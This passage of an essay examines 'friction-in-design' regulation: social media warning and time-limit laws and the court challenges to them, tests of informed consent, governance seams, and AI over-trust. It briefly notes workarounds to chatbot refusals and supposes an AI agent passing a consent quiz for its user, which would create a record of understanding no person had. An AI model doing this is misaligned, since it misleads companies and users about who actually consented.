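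The follow-up also found, surprisingly, that neither understanding nor fear accounted for the change in behaviour, although some designs were better at informing people and others at conveying a risk of harm. Perhaps the interruption itself caused much of the change. That would support the general idea of friction but weaken the claim that these warnings work by making people think. It could also mean that people were just avoiding a nuisance.

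Frischmann and Benesch suggest two measures that take more effort than clicking a box away. A comprehension check would test whether users understand how widely a post might spread, and a "social proof" check would ask whether they want to run it by a close contact first. The article gives no results for either.

A law requiring TikTok's "sensitive content" warning would fail Frischmann and Benesch's neutrality condition, because the platform must classify a video's content before deciding whether to show the warning. They note that TikTok's design steers users towards skipping the video, but that the warning may make some people more eager to watch.

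Without a content trigger, platforms must show alerts on every post or choose posts arbitrarily. Frischmann and Benesch concede that alerts on every post could be burdensome and could train people to ignore them. They propose showing alerts at random, which would reduce the repetition but waste most of the alerts. Suppose one post in a hundred would benefit from a second look, and a platform shows alerts on one post in ten at random. About 99 of every 100 alerts would interrupt someone needlessly, and 90 percent of the posts that needed a second look would get no alert. Triggers based on behaviour, such as Twitter's prompt to users sharing a link they haven't opened, seem more promising because they respond to carelessness regardless of topic.

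### Interface rules and the Nudge Act

The last group of proposals concerns the design of menus and feeds. Regulators might require settings menus to be grey instead of using colours that nudge users, or require platforms to replace infinite scrolling with short delays and steps that users must complete to continue. They might also require active choice, as when a supermarket asks every customer whether they want a paper or plastic bag, instead of handing out paper unless the customer asks for plastic.

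For the iPhone's location switch, Frischmann and Benesch would combine grey menus with a requirement that users turn tracking on and off for each app as needed. They admit this requirement could annoy users and developers, but doubt it would raise a First Amendment objection. They cite no study of whether grey menus or interrupted feeds change what people do.

Senators Amy Klobuchar and Cynthia Lummis introduced the Nudge Act, which would have paid for some of this research because it covered greyscale phone settings as well as alerts, but Congress didn't pass it. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would have supported the studies, and the Federal Trade Commission would have written any rules after public comment.

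### Virginia's one-hour limit

Without waiting for that research, several state legislatures have passed laws since 2023 that interrupt or limit social media use, mainly by minors. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, YouTube and Reddit, has challenged many of them. The cases partly test Frischmann and Benesch's prediction that courts will apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral friction rules and that such rules can survive it.

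Virginia defended its law with an argument much like theirs. SB 854 requires platforms to use commercially reasonable methods to find out which users are under 16 and limit those users to one hour a day on each service unless a parent changes the limit. The state's attorney general called this a reasonable time, place and manner restriction to protect children from addictive features.

Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia rejected that defence and blocked enforcement in her *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). The law exempted interactive gaming and services that consist primarily of news, sports, entertainment, e-commerce or material chosen by the provider. Giles found that it therefore drew lines by subject matter and favoured what providers select over what users post. The state had said that binge-watching *Bluey*, a children's cartoon,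 does not raise the same mental health concerns as "doomscrolling on Instagram". In her view, this confirmed that the law's preference for certain speakers reflected a preference about content.

The judge applied strict scrutiny and accepted that protecting children is a compelling interest, but found that the law probably failed because Virginia had less restrictive options, such as running advertising campaigns to teach parents how to use existing controls. This part of the ruling fits Frischmann and Benesch's earlier warning that courts would apply intermediate scrutiny to friction rules only if legislators drafted them neutrally.

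Giles concluded that the law would probably fail intermediate scrutiny too. It covered too much, because adults would have to prove their age before using sites full of protected speech, and too little, because it left out gaming, which can also be addictive. This conclusion is worse for Frischmann and Benesch, because they had relied on Leslie Kendrick's observation that almost all laws pass this test.

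Legislators can make a law less burdensome by adding exemptions, but exemptions can also make the law content based and invite the objection that it ignores part of the problem. Frischmann and Benesch had noticed this difficulty in an earlier case. When the Seventh Circuit struck down an Illinois city's anti-panhandling ordinance after *Reed*, it said that the ordinance's distinctions seemed meant to make it less restrictive, which should have counted in its favour.

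Virginia's law is also harsher than most of what Frischmann and Benesch propose. It closes the service after an hour unless a parent intervenes, whereas a delay leaves the user free to continue. A rule that briefly paused everyone's feed would need no age check or exemptions, so it would avoid several of Giles's objections, though it would affect many more people.

A Fourth Circuit panel voted 2–1 in August 2026 to leave the injunction in force during Virginia's appeal, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*. At a hearing in late October, one judge said the law had a "big brother atmosphere" and suggested he would side with the district court, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*.

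### Colorado's pop-ups

Colorado's HB 24-1136 is closer to an alert. It requires platforms with more than 100,000 active users in the state to give minors research-supported information about how social media affects the developing brain and health. A platform can design its own method or use a pop-up. The pop-up must appear when a minor has spent an hour on the platform within 24 hours or uses it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and it must reappear at least every 30 minutes.

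Colorado's law used a neutral trigger, the clock, for its warnings, but a federal court still preliminarily enjoined it. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge William Martínez looked at what the companies had to tell their users. Colorado argued that the warnings were factual commercial disclosures, which would have qualified them for the lenient *Zauderer* standard. Martínez reasoned that they advertised nothing, referred to no particular product and ran against the companies' economic interest, so he treated them as compelled non-commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. Companies could choose the wording, but that made no difference to him because every version had to convey the state's belief that heavy use may be risky.

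He suggested that Colorado could encourage companies to give warnings voluntarily or deliver them to minors itself, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Federal court pauses Colorado law requiring social media warnings for younger users* (2025). State Senator Judy Amabile, one of the law's main sponsors, called it "so benign".

The decision is consistent with Frischmann and Benesch's main theory, because a law that prescribes a message goes beyond regulating time, place or manner. But it undercuts their optimism about alerts. An alert with a health message now looks much riskier legally than a blank pause or a plain display of time spent. If Kaiser's results carry over to social media use, the interruption could be what changes behaviour, and a state might lose little by dropping the message. Nobody has established that the results carry over to teenagers scrolling late at night.

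Colorado appealed to the Tenth Circuit and filed its opening brief on May 11, 2026, according to NetChoice. Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief supporting Colorado, so the idea has support across parties and regions.

Minnesota faces a similar dispute over a law that requires mental health warnings when users log in. The law was on hold by July 1, according to Hoggard's *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* (2026). NetChoice argues that the law turns companies into "mouthpieces" for the state, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*. In August, Attorney General Keith Ellison countered that there was "little risk" of chilling speech, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026). New York passed legislation in 2024 to restrict addictive feeds for minors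 and in 2025 to require warning labels.

### California's defaults and feeds

The court ruling that best supports Frischmann and Benesch so far concerns California's SB 976, which bars platforms from giving minors personalised "addictive feeds" and makes minors' accounts private by default, unless a parent consents otherwise. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit found that the private default satisfied intermediate scrutiny, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025). A default setting is an interface rule, and the court applied the level of scrutiny that Frischmann and Benesch had predicted.

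The Ninth Circuit also left the feed restrictions in place, so California may enforce them for now. The district court had found the definition of an addictive feed content neutral. It had also concluded that it couldn't judge the feed provisions as a whole, because the record didn't adequately show their scope across the internet, according to Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice LLC v. Bonta*. A company with better evidence about its own feed could still win a challenge to them.

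One California provision, which required platforms to hide the number of likes and shares from minors by default, failed. The district court considered it neutral, but the Ninth Circuit found it content based and not the least restrictive means, according to Particle.news' *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds California Law Curbing 'Addictive' Social Media Feeds*, an aggregator's summary. If a number on a screen counts as content, a rule that makes platforms show users an estimate of their reach is in more danger than Frischmann and Benesch assumed, though a rule about how long a post takes to appear is not.

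### A shift in the appeals courts

Other appeals courts became more receptive to state restrictions in 2026. A divided Sixth Circuit panel revived an Ohio law requiring parental consent before children under 16 can open social media accounts, according to Law360's *Split 6th Circ. Revives Ohio's Social Media Age Limit Law*. In October, the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to Georgia's law on access for under-16s, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). The same court also allowed Florida to enforce its limits on children's use, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*.

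These laws restrict access more than a short delay would, so the rulings should encourage anyone drafting a friction rule for minors. They offer less support for Frischmann and Benesch's proposals, most of which would slow adults as well as children. Even the judges who blocked the Colorado and Virginia laws accepted that the states have a compelling interest in protecting children. A state that wants to delay adults' posts would have to find a different interest and show that the delay serves it.

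## Friction in digital contracts and AI systems

Friction may be easier to require in online contracts than in social media feeds. Frischmann and Benesch suggested that a mandatory step before a contract might not trigger First Amendment review, and contract law already determines which clicks are binding. Frischmann has developed his case for friction furthest in the area of contracts, working with the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. In *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design* (2025), they propose abolishing one-click contracts. Companies would instead use software that produces evidence that customers understand the important terms.

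### Why a click proves so little

Frischmann and Vardi think genuine agreement became a fiction when companies adopted boilerplate, the standard terms that most people can't understand and nobody reads. In their view, moving boilerplate online made the problem worse. Each extra contract costs a company almost nothing, so companies use too many. Constant clicking reinforces the habit of acting on cue that Frischmann and Selinger had described. The terms also tie customers to many strangers, including advertisers, data brokers and AI training systems.

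Courts have traditionally held people to terms they had a chance to read. Nancy Kim, a contracts scholar, discusses this "duty to read" in *Slowing Down the Clicks* (2026), her review of the article for the online journal Jotwell. She explains that Frischmann and Vardi consider the duty unfair online because companies deliberately make the terms unreadable and design the page to get a click. Frischmann and Vardi would instead give companies a duty to teach.

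Kim's review is favorable, and it appeared in a journal subtitled "The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)". She thinks the proposal fits recent court decisions, which consider a website's design when deciding whether a contract exists, and she agrees that changes in legal doctrine won't solve the problem alone. She also sees a benefit in making companies teach users about their terms, because teaching costs money and would give companies a reason not to add terms just because they can.

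Frischmann and Selinger also describe the problem with a reverse Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine's conversation from a person's. The reverse version is used to check whether a person in a particular setting behaves any differently than a simple machine would. Someone who clicks "I agree" whatever the terms say behaves just like a simple script. This is more a fault of the setting than of the person, who may be quite rational to skip terms that nobody can negotiate.

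### Evidence that a person understood

Demonstrably informed consent requires a company to produce reliable evidence that a person meant to agree and understood the terms that matter. The company's software would teach those terms, confirm that the person understood them, verify who was agreeing, and keep the results. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) apply this standard to personal data. They argue that the cost would not be prohibitive, because companies already use similar checks in online ethics training. However, passing such a course may be weak evidence that someone understood it.

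Frischmann and Rajtmajer have since helped test the idea in an experiment. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents of children aged 3 to 8 to decide whether their child could use a learning website. Each parent read one of six versions of the site's privacy policy, then answered six questions from memory. Parents needed at least five correct answers to pass.

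| Version of the policy | Passed first time | Median reading time | Found the process a burden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 17% | 10 seconds | 17% |
| Key terms highlighted | 19% | 8 seconds | 19% |
| Highlights with explanations | 21% | 39 seconds | 41% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 42% | 70 seconds | 31% |
| Highlights in timed sections | 31% | 55 seconds | 24% |
| Highlights and explanations in timed sections | 15% | 51 seconds | 44% |

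The pass rate with slides was more than double the rate with plain text, but the evidence for that difference is weak. Pass rates differed significantly across the six groups taken together, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, Ma and colleagues report a reliable difference only between the slides and the version in the last row. Average scores did not differ significantly. The version in the last row had the lowest pass rate even though it combined more kinds of friction than most of the others, so adding friction does not guarantee understanding.

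Parents who saw the slides finished the quiz faster, which offset some of the extra reading time. Their median time for reading and quiz together was 152 seconds, compared with 122 for plain text.

The experiment's clearest finding is that understanding the policy made no visible difference to whether parents consented. In the three versions that let parents consent whether or not they passed, 107 of the 110 who failed consented, as did 31 of the 32 who passed. A reverse Turing test is meant to detect this kind of behaviour. However, the participants were paid and their choice was pretend, and a well-informed parent might accept the same terms.

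The parents also overestimated their own understanding. In the plain-text group, parents claimed in about four in five survey answers that they had fully read or understood the policy, but fewer than one in five parents passed the test. This supports testing people instead of asking them to tick a box saying they understand.

A strict test would turn many people away. Parents who failed after the slides could review them and try again, but 22 of the 48 had not passed after two attempts. First-time pass rates rose with education, from 12 percent of parents with a high school education or less to 32 percent of those with a graduate degree.

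Scores also depend on which questions are asked. On the first attempt, 78 percent of parents correctly answered the question about deleting a child's data, but only 32 percent correctly answered the one about how to resolve disputes with the company. A company that wrote its own test could appear to explain its terms well by asking about deletion.

### Tests that people resent or game

Kim's review does not address the obvious objection that people will resent these tests or find ways around them. The burden figures suggest that some people might resent them, and Ma and colleagues did not test whether people would game them. In their study, parents learned which answers were wrong before retaking the same questions, so some could have improved by elimination. With unlimited attempts, anyone could pass that way, and a chatbot could supply the answers sooner.

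The best reply is that companies should use such tests rarely. Ma and colleagues recommend the lightest friction that produces reliable evidence, with stronger measures for higher-stakes terms. A company that loses customers whenever it quizzes them would also have a reason to cut its terms, but this pressure is weaker on a dominant company whose customers have no alternative.

Even scholars who favour friction doubt how much consent can achieve. In the Georgetown concept paper *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (April 2025), Cohen, Edwards and colleagues warn that repeated requests for consent exhaust people, and that the control they offer is often illusory because a company can train a system on data from the few who agree and then use that system on everybody. They would prefer to give regulators more power over how the systems are designed.

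That power would include mandating "beneficial friction", such as page breaks in place of infinite scrolling. Cohen and colleagues want agencies to be able to adjust a rule as they learn, for instance by raising or lowering the number of times users may repost a message. An agency would then have less trouble justifying a five-second delay over a two-second one, because it could start with a guess and correct it. They note that under current procedures even an "informal" federal rule takes about four years on average.

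### Boundaries where someone can check

Cohen and colleagues also want regulators to be able to require governance seams, like the one Frischmann and Benesch hoped a border delay would create. Paul Ohm, who co-wrote their paper, had developed the concept with Frischmann two years earlier, so the paper is not independent support for it. In *Governance Seams*, Frischmann and Ohm (2023) find such boundaries in many familiar places, including jury rooms and the walls of a home.

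One of their examples is anonymous exam grading. A registrar gives each student a number to write on the exam instead of a name. Professors grade the exams without seeing which number belongs to which student, then return the scores to the registrar, who matches them to names. Involving the registrar slows the process, but it keeps a professor's opinion of a student out of the grade. It also gives students who suspect bias a procedure they can inspect.

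Frischmann and Ohm list four things that seams enable. A seam marks a boundary that people can recognise and make rules about. It gives people a place to observe what crosses that boundary. It can give separate systems a defined way to work together, as when a platform publishes an interface for outside apps. And it can control what information people collect, combine and share.

Many seams begin informally, as groups separate themselves from outsiders or divide up their work, and people later write these seams into contracts, software or law. Companies dismantle them when they merge databases or integrate products, usually citing efficiency. New devices can also erode a seam without anyone deciding to remove it, as when a smart speaker transmits conversations beyond the walls of a home. Frischmann and Ohm worry most that each of these changes shifts power, often without anyone noticing.

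They say regulators can preserve an existing seam, restore one that a company has removed, or draw a new one where oversight is lacking. The Microsoft antitrust case is an example of restoration. The US government accused the company of erasing the line between its Windows operating system and its Internet Explorer browser to disadvantage a rival, Netscape Navigator. The settlement required Microsoft to disclose the interfaces that other companies' software needed to work with Windows.

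Frischmann and Ohm would bar smart home devices from sharing data with outsiders about activity inside the home, with narrow exceptions. A company that wanted more data would have to ask the resident each time, at the moment it needed the data, and might have to show that the resident understood the request. This is stricter than blanket consent, but it could bring back the stream of requests that Cohen and colleagues warn about.

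Frischmann and Ohm also apply the idea to large language models. They credit OpenAI with keeping an interface between its model and ChatGPT's users, which lets the company refuse some requests and block a newly discovered workaround for everyone at once. Meta tried to restrict access to the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, to academic researchers. The weights leaked to the public within 24 hours, and after that neither Meta nor any government could easily control what people built with them. Frischmann and Ohm were unsure whether the leak would do more harm than good, but they prefer releases that can still be governed later.

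The ChatGPT example also shows a limit of the concept, because OpenAI's interface lets the company, not the public, decide what to refuse. Frischmann and Ohm accept that a seam makes power accountable only if someone designs it to do so, so even a well-placed seam can serve the wrong people.

### Friction against over-trust in AI

Frischmann comments most directly on AI in his interview with Speculative Friction. He worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, and about experts losing skills they no longer practise. His example is a tool that takes notes during a patient's visit, where friction should make sure that clinicians still use their own expertise. He is similarly concerned that students who write essays with ChatGPT may lose skills or never develop them.

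Frischmann doesn't want people to avoid AI, and he suggests that a chatbot could translate terms of service into plain language. That would support the teaching part of demonstrably informed consent. It would also encourage automation bias, because a customer who can't follow the contract can't check the chatbot's summary, and the company that wrote the terms may have supplied the chatbot.

Frischmann refuses to call AI a partner and compares it to his phone, his calculator and a temperature knob. In his view, people who treat a tool as a person credit it with a will it doesn't have. He says a system that mimics empathy "should scare you, not reassure you", because somebody designed it to achieve an outcome the user may not want.

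The evidence on whether friction reduces over-trust is mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group only reviewed the work. The others first had to identify the plan's assumptions, consider what would happen if a key step changed, or do both.

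People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who considered changes accepted it most often. The gap between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. The abstract's statement that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore true only in comparison with the other prompt.

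A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, exactly reverses the order of the four groups in the raw results. It also reverses which tasks people found harder. The most likely explanation is that the researchers coded the outcome backwards. As reported, the assumptions prompt cut the odds of accurate feedback to less than half of those with no prompt. If the coding is backwards, the prompt roughly doubled the odds, which would support the case for friction, but someone needs to check the coding.

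The prompts did not significantly increase mental workload. Participants rated the question about changed steps as more helpful, even though it did worse. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which the interventions that best reduced over-trust were often those people found most frustrating. A company that chooses friction based on customer satisfaction could easily choose a less effective kind.

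### Reminders from companion chatbots

In 2025, New York and California enacted laws that add a form of friction to the simulated empathy that worries Frischmann. Both laws cover companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or romantic partner, and require recurring reminders. The table applies Frischmann and Benesch's six questions to the reminders as enacted, but the answers are not theirs.

| Question | New York | California |
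| --- | --- | --- |
| What type of friction? | A notice during the conversation | A notice during the conversation |
| What direct effect? | Draws attention, but requires no pause or reply | Draws attention, but requires no pause or reply |
| What architecture? | A timer and a written or spoken message | A timer and a conspicuous message |
| What purpose? | Remind users that they are not talking to a human | Remind minors that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break |
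| When does it apply? | At the start, though no more than once a day is necessary, then at least every three hours of continuing use | At least every three hours of continuing use, for users the operator knows are minors |
| Who governs it? | The legislature sets the message and interval, and the attorney general enforces them | The legislature sets the message and interval, and injured users can sue |

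The second and fifth rows show how mild this friction is. If a teenager in California talks to a chatbot for two hours and 50 minutes every evening, the law doesn't require the recurring reminder to appear. A company could presumably satisfy the law with a conspicuous line of text that the user can scroll past. Ben Kaiser's research on disinformation warnings suggests that people ignore such notices unless they have to respond. A short pause, or a button to press before continuing, would come closer to what Frischmann means by friction.

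The reminders may also not serve their purpose, since many users of a companion chatbot presumably know that it is software, and a reminder doesn't stop it from imitating affection. Like Colorado's pop-ups, the reminders are messages required by law. But telling users that they are talking to a machine is plainly factual, so it should be easier to defend than a health warning, though California's suggestion to take a break is closer to advice.

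### When software does the clicking

All of these measures assume that a person is at the screen. That assumption is becoming less reliable because of AI agents, programs that carry out a user's instructions with some independence. Desai (2026) describes them as "out of the lab, in ever-growing use". If an agent is shopping for someone, a slide that stays up for five seconds delays the purchase without making anyone think. The agent may also pass the quiz, leaving the company with a record of understanding that no person had. A CAPTCHA might keep the agent out, but the customer would then lose its help.

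Kahana writes in *The Privacy Veil* that reading the privacy policies an average American encounters would take 30 working days a year, and proposes a legally recognised AI intermediary to read and negotiate them. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* more modestly predicts that cheap agents will automatically reject terms that invade their users' privacy. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) suggests that agents could relieve consumers of the many standard disclosures they face. Such agents would protect people by removing friction for them, while adding some for companies with bad terms.

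According to the newsletter profhoffman (2026), electronic-transactions statutes in 49 US states treat whatever an agent does, including clicking, as the act of whoever deployed it. This rule settles who is liable, but it conflicts with demonstrably informed consent, which depends on what a person intended and understood. A user could be bound by terms that no human on their side had seen.

Searches found no statement by Frischmann about software agents that consent for their users, so applying his ideas to them is an inference. His view that software has no will suggests that an agent's click could not in itself count as consent. The friction would then have to come earlier, when a person authorises the agent.

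Suppose an AI agent makes 200 purchases a year. If its user has to approve each one, the agent saves little effort and the user will soon approve everything without looking. If the user clicks "allow" once, that click accepts 200 contracts, which is worse than the one-click contracts Frischmann and Vardi want to abolish. The user could instead set a spending limit and rule out certain terms, such as the sale of personal data or the loss of the right to sue. The software could check that the user understood these limits, and the agent would stop and ask only when a purchase fell outside them.

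The point of authorisation could then work as a governance seam, where a record of what the user allowed could be compared with what the agent did. But a company that earns money from the purchases would have a strong incentive to make authorisation as smooth as possible, so a regulator might have to require the friction. Even a careful user can't show that they understand terms the agent hasn't encountered yet. Unless the standard accepted informed consent to general limits, many contracts that agents make would fail it.
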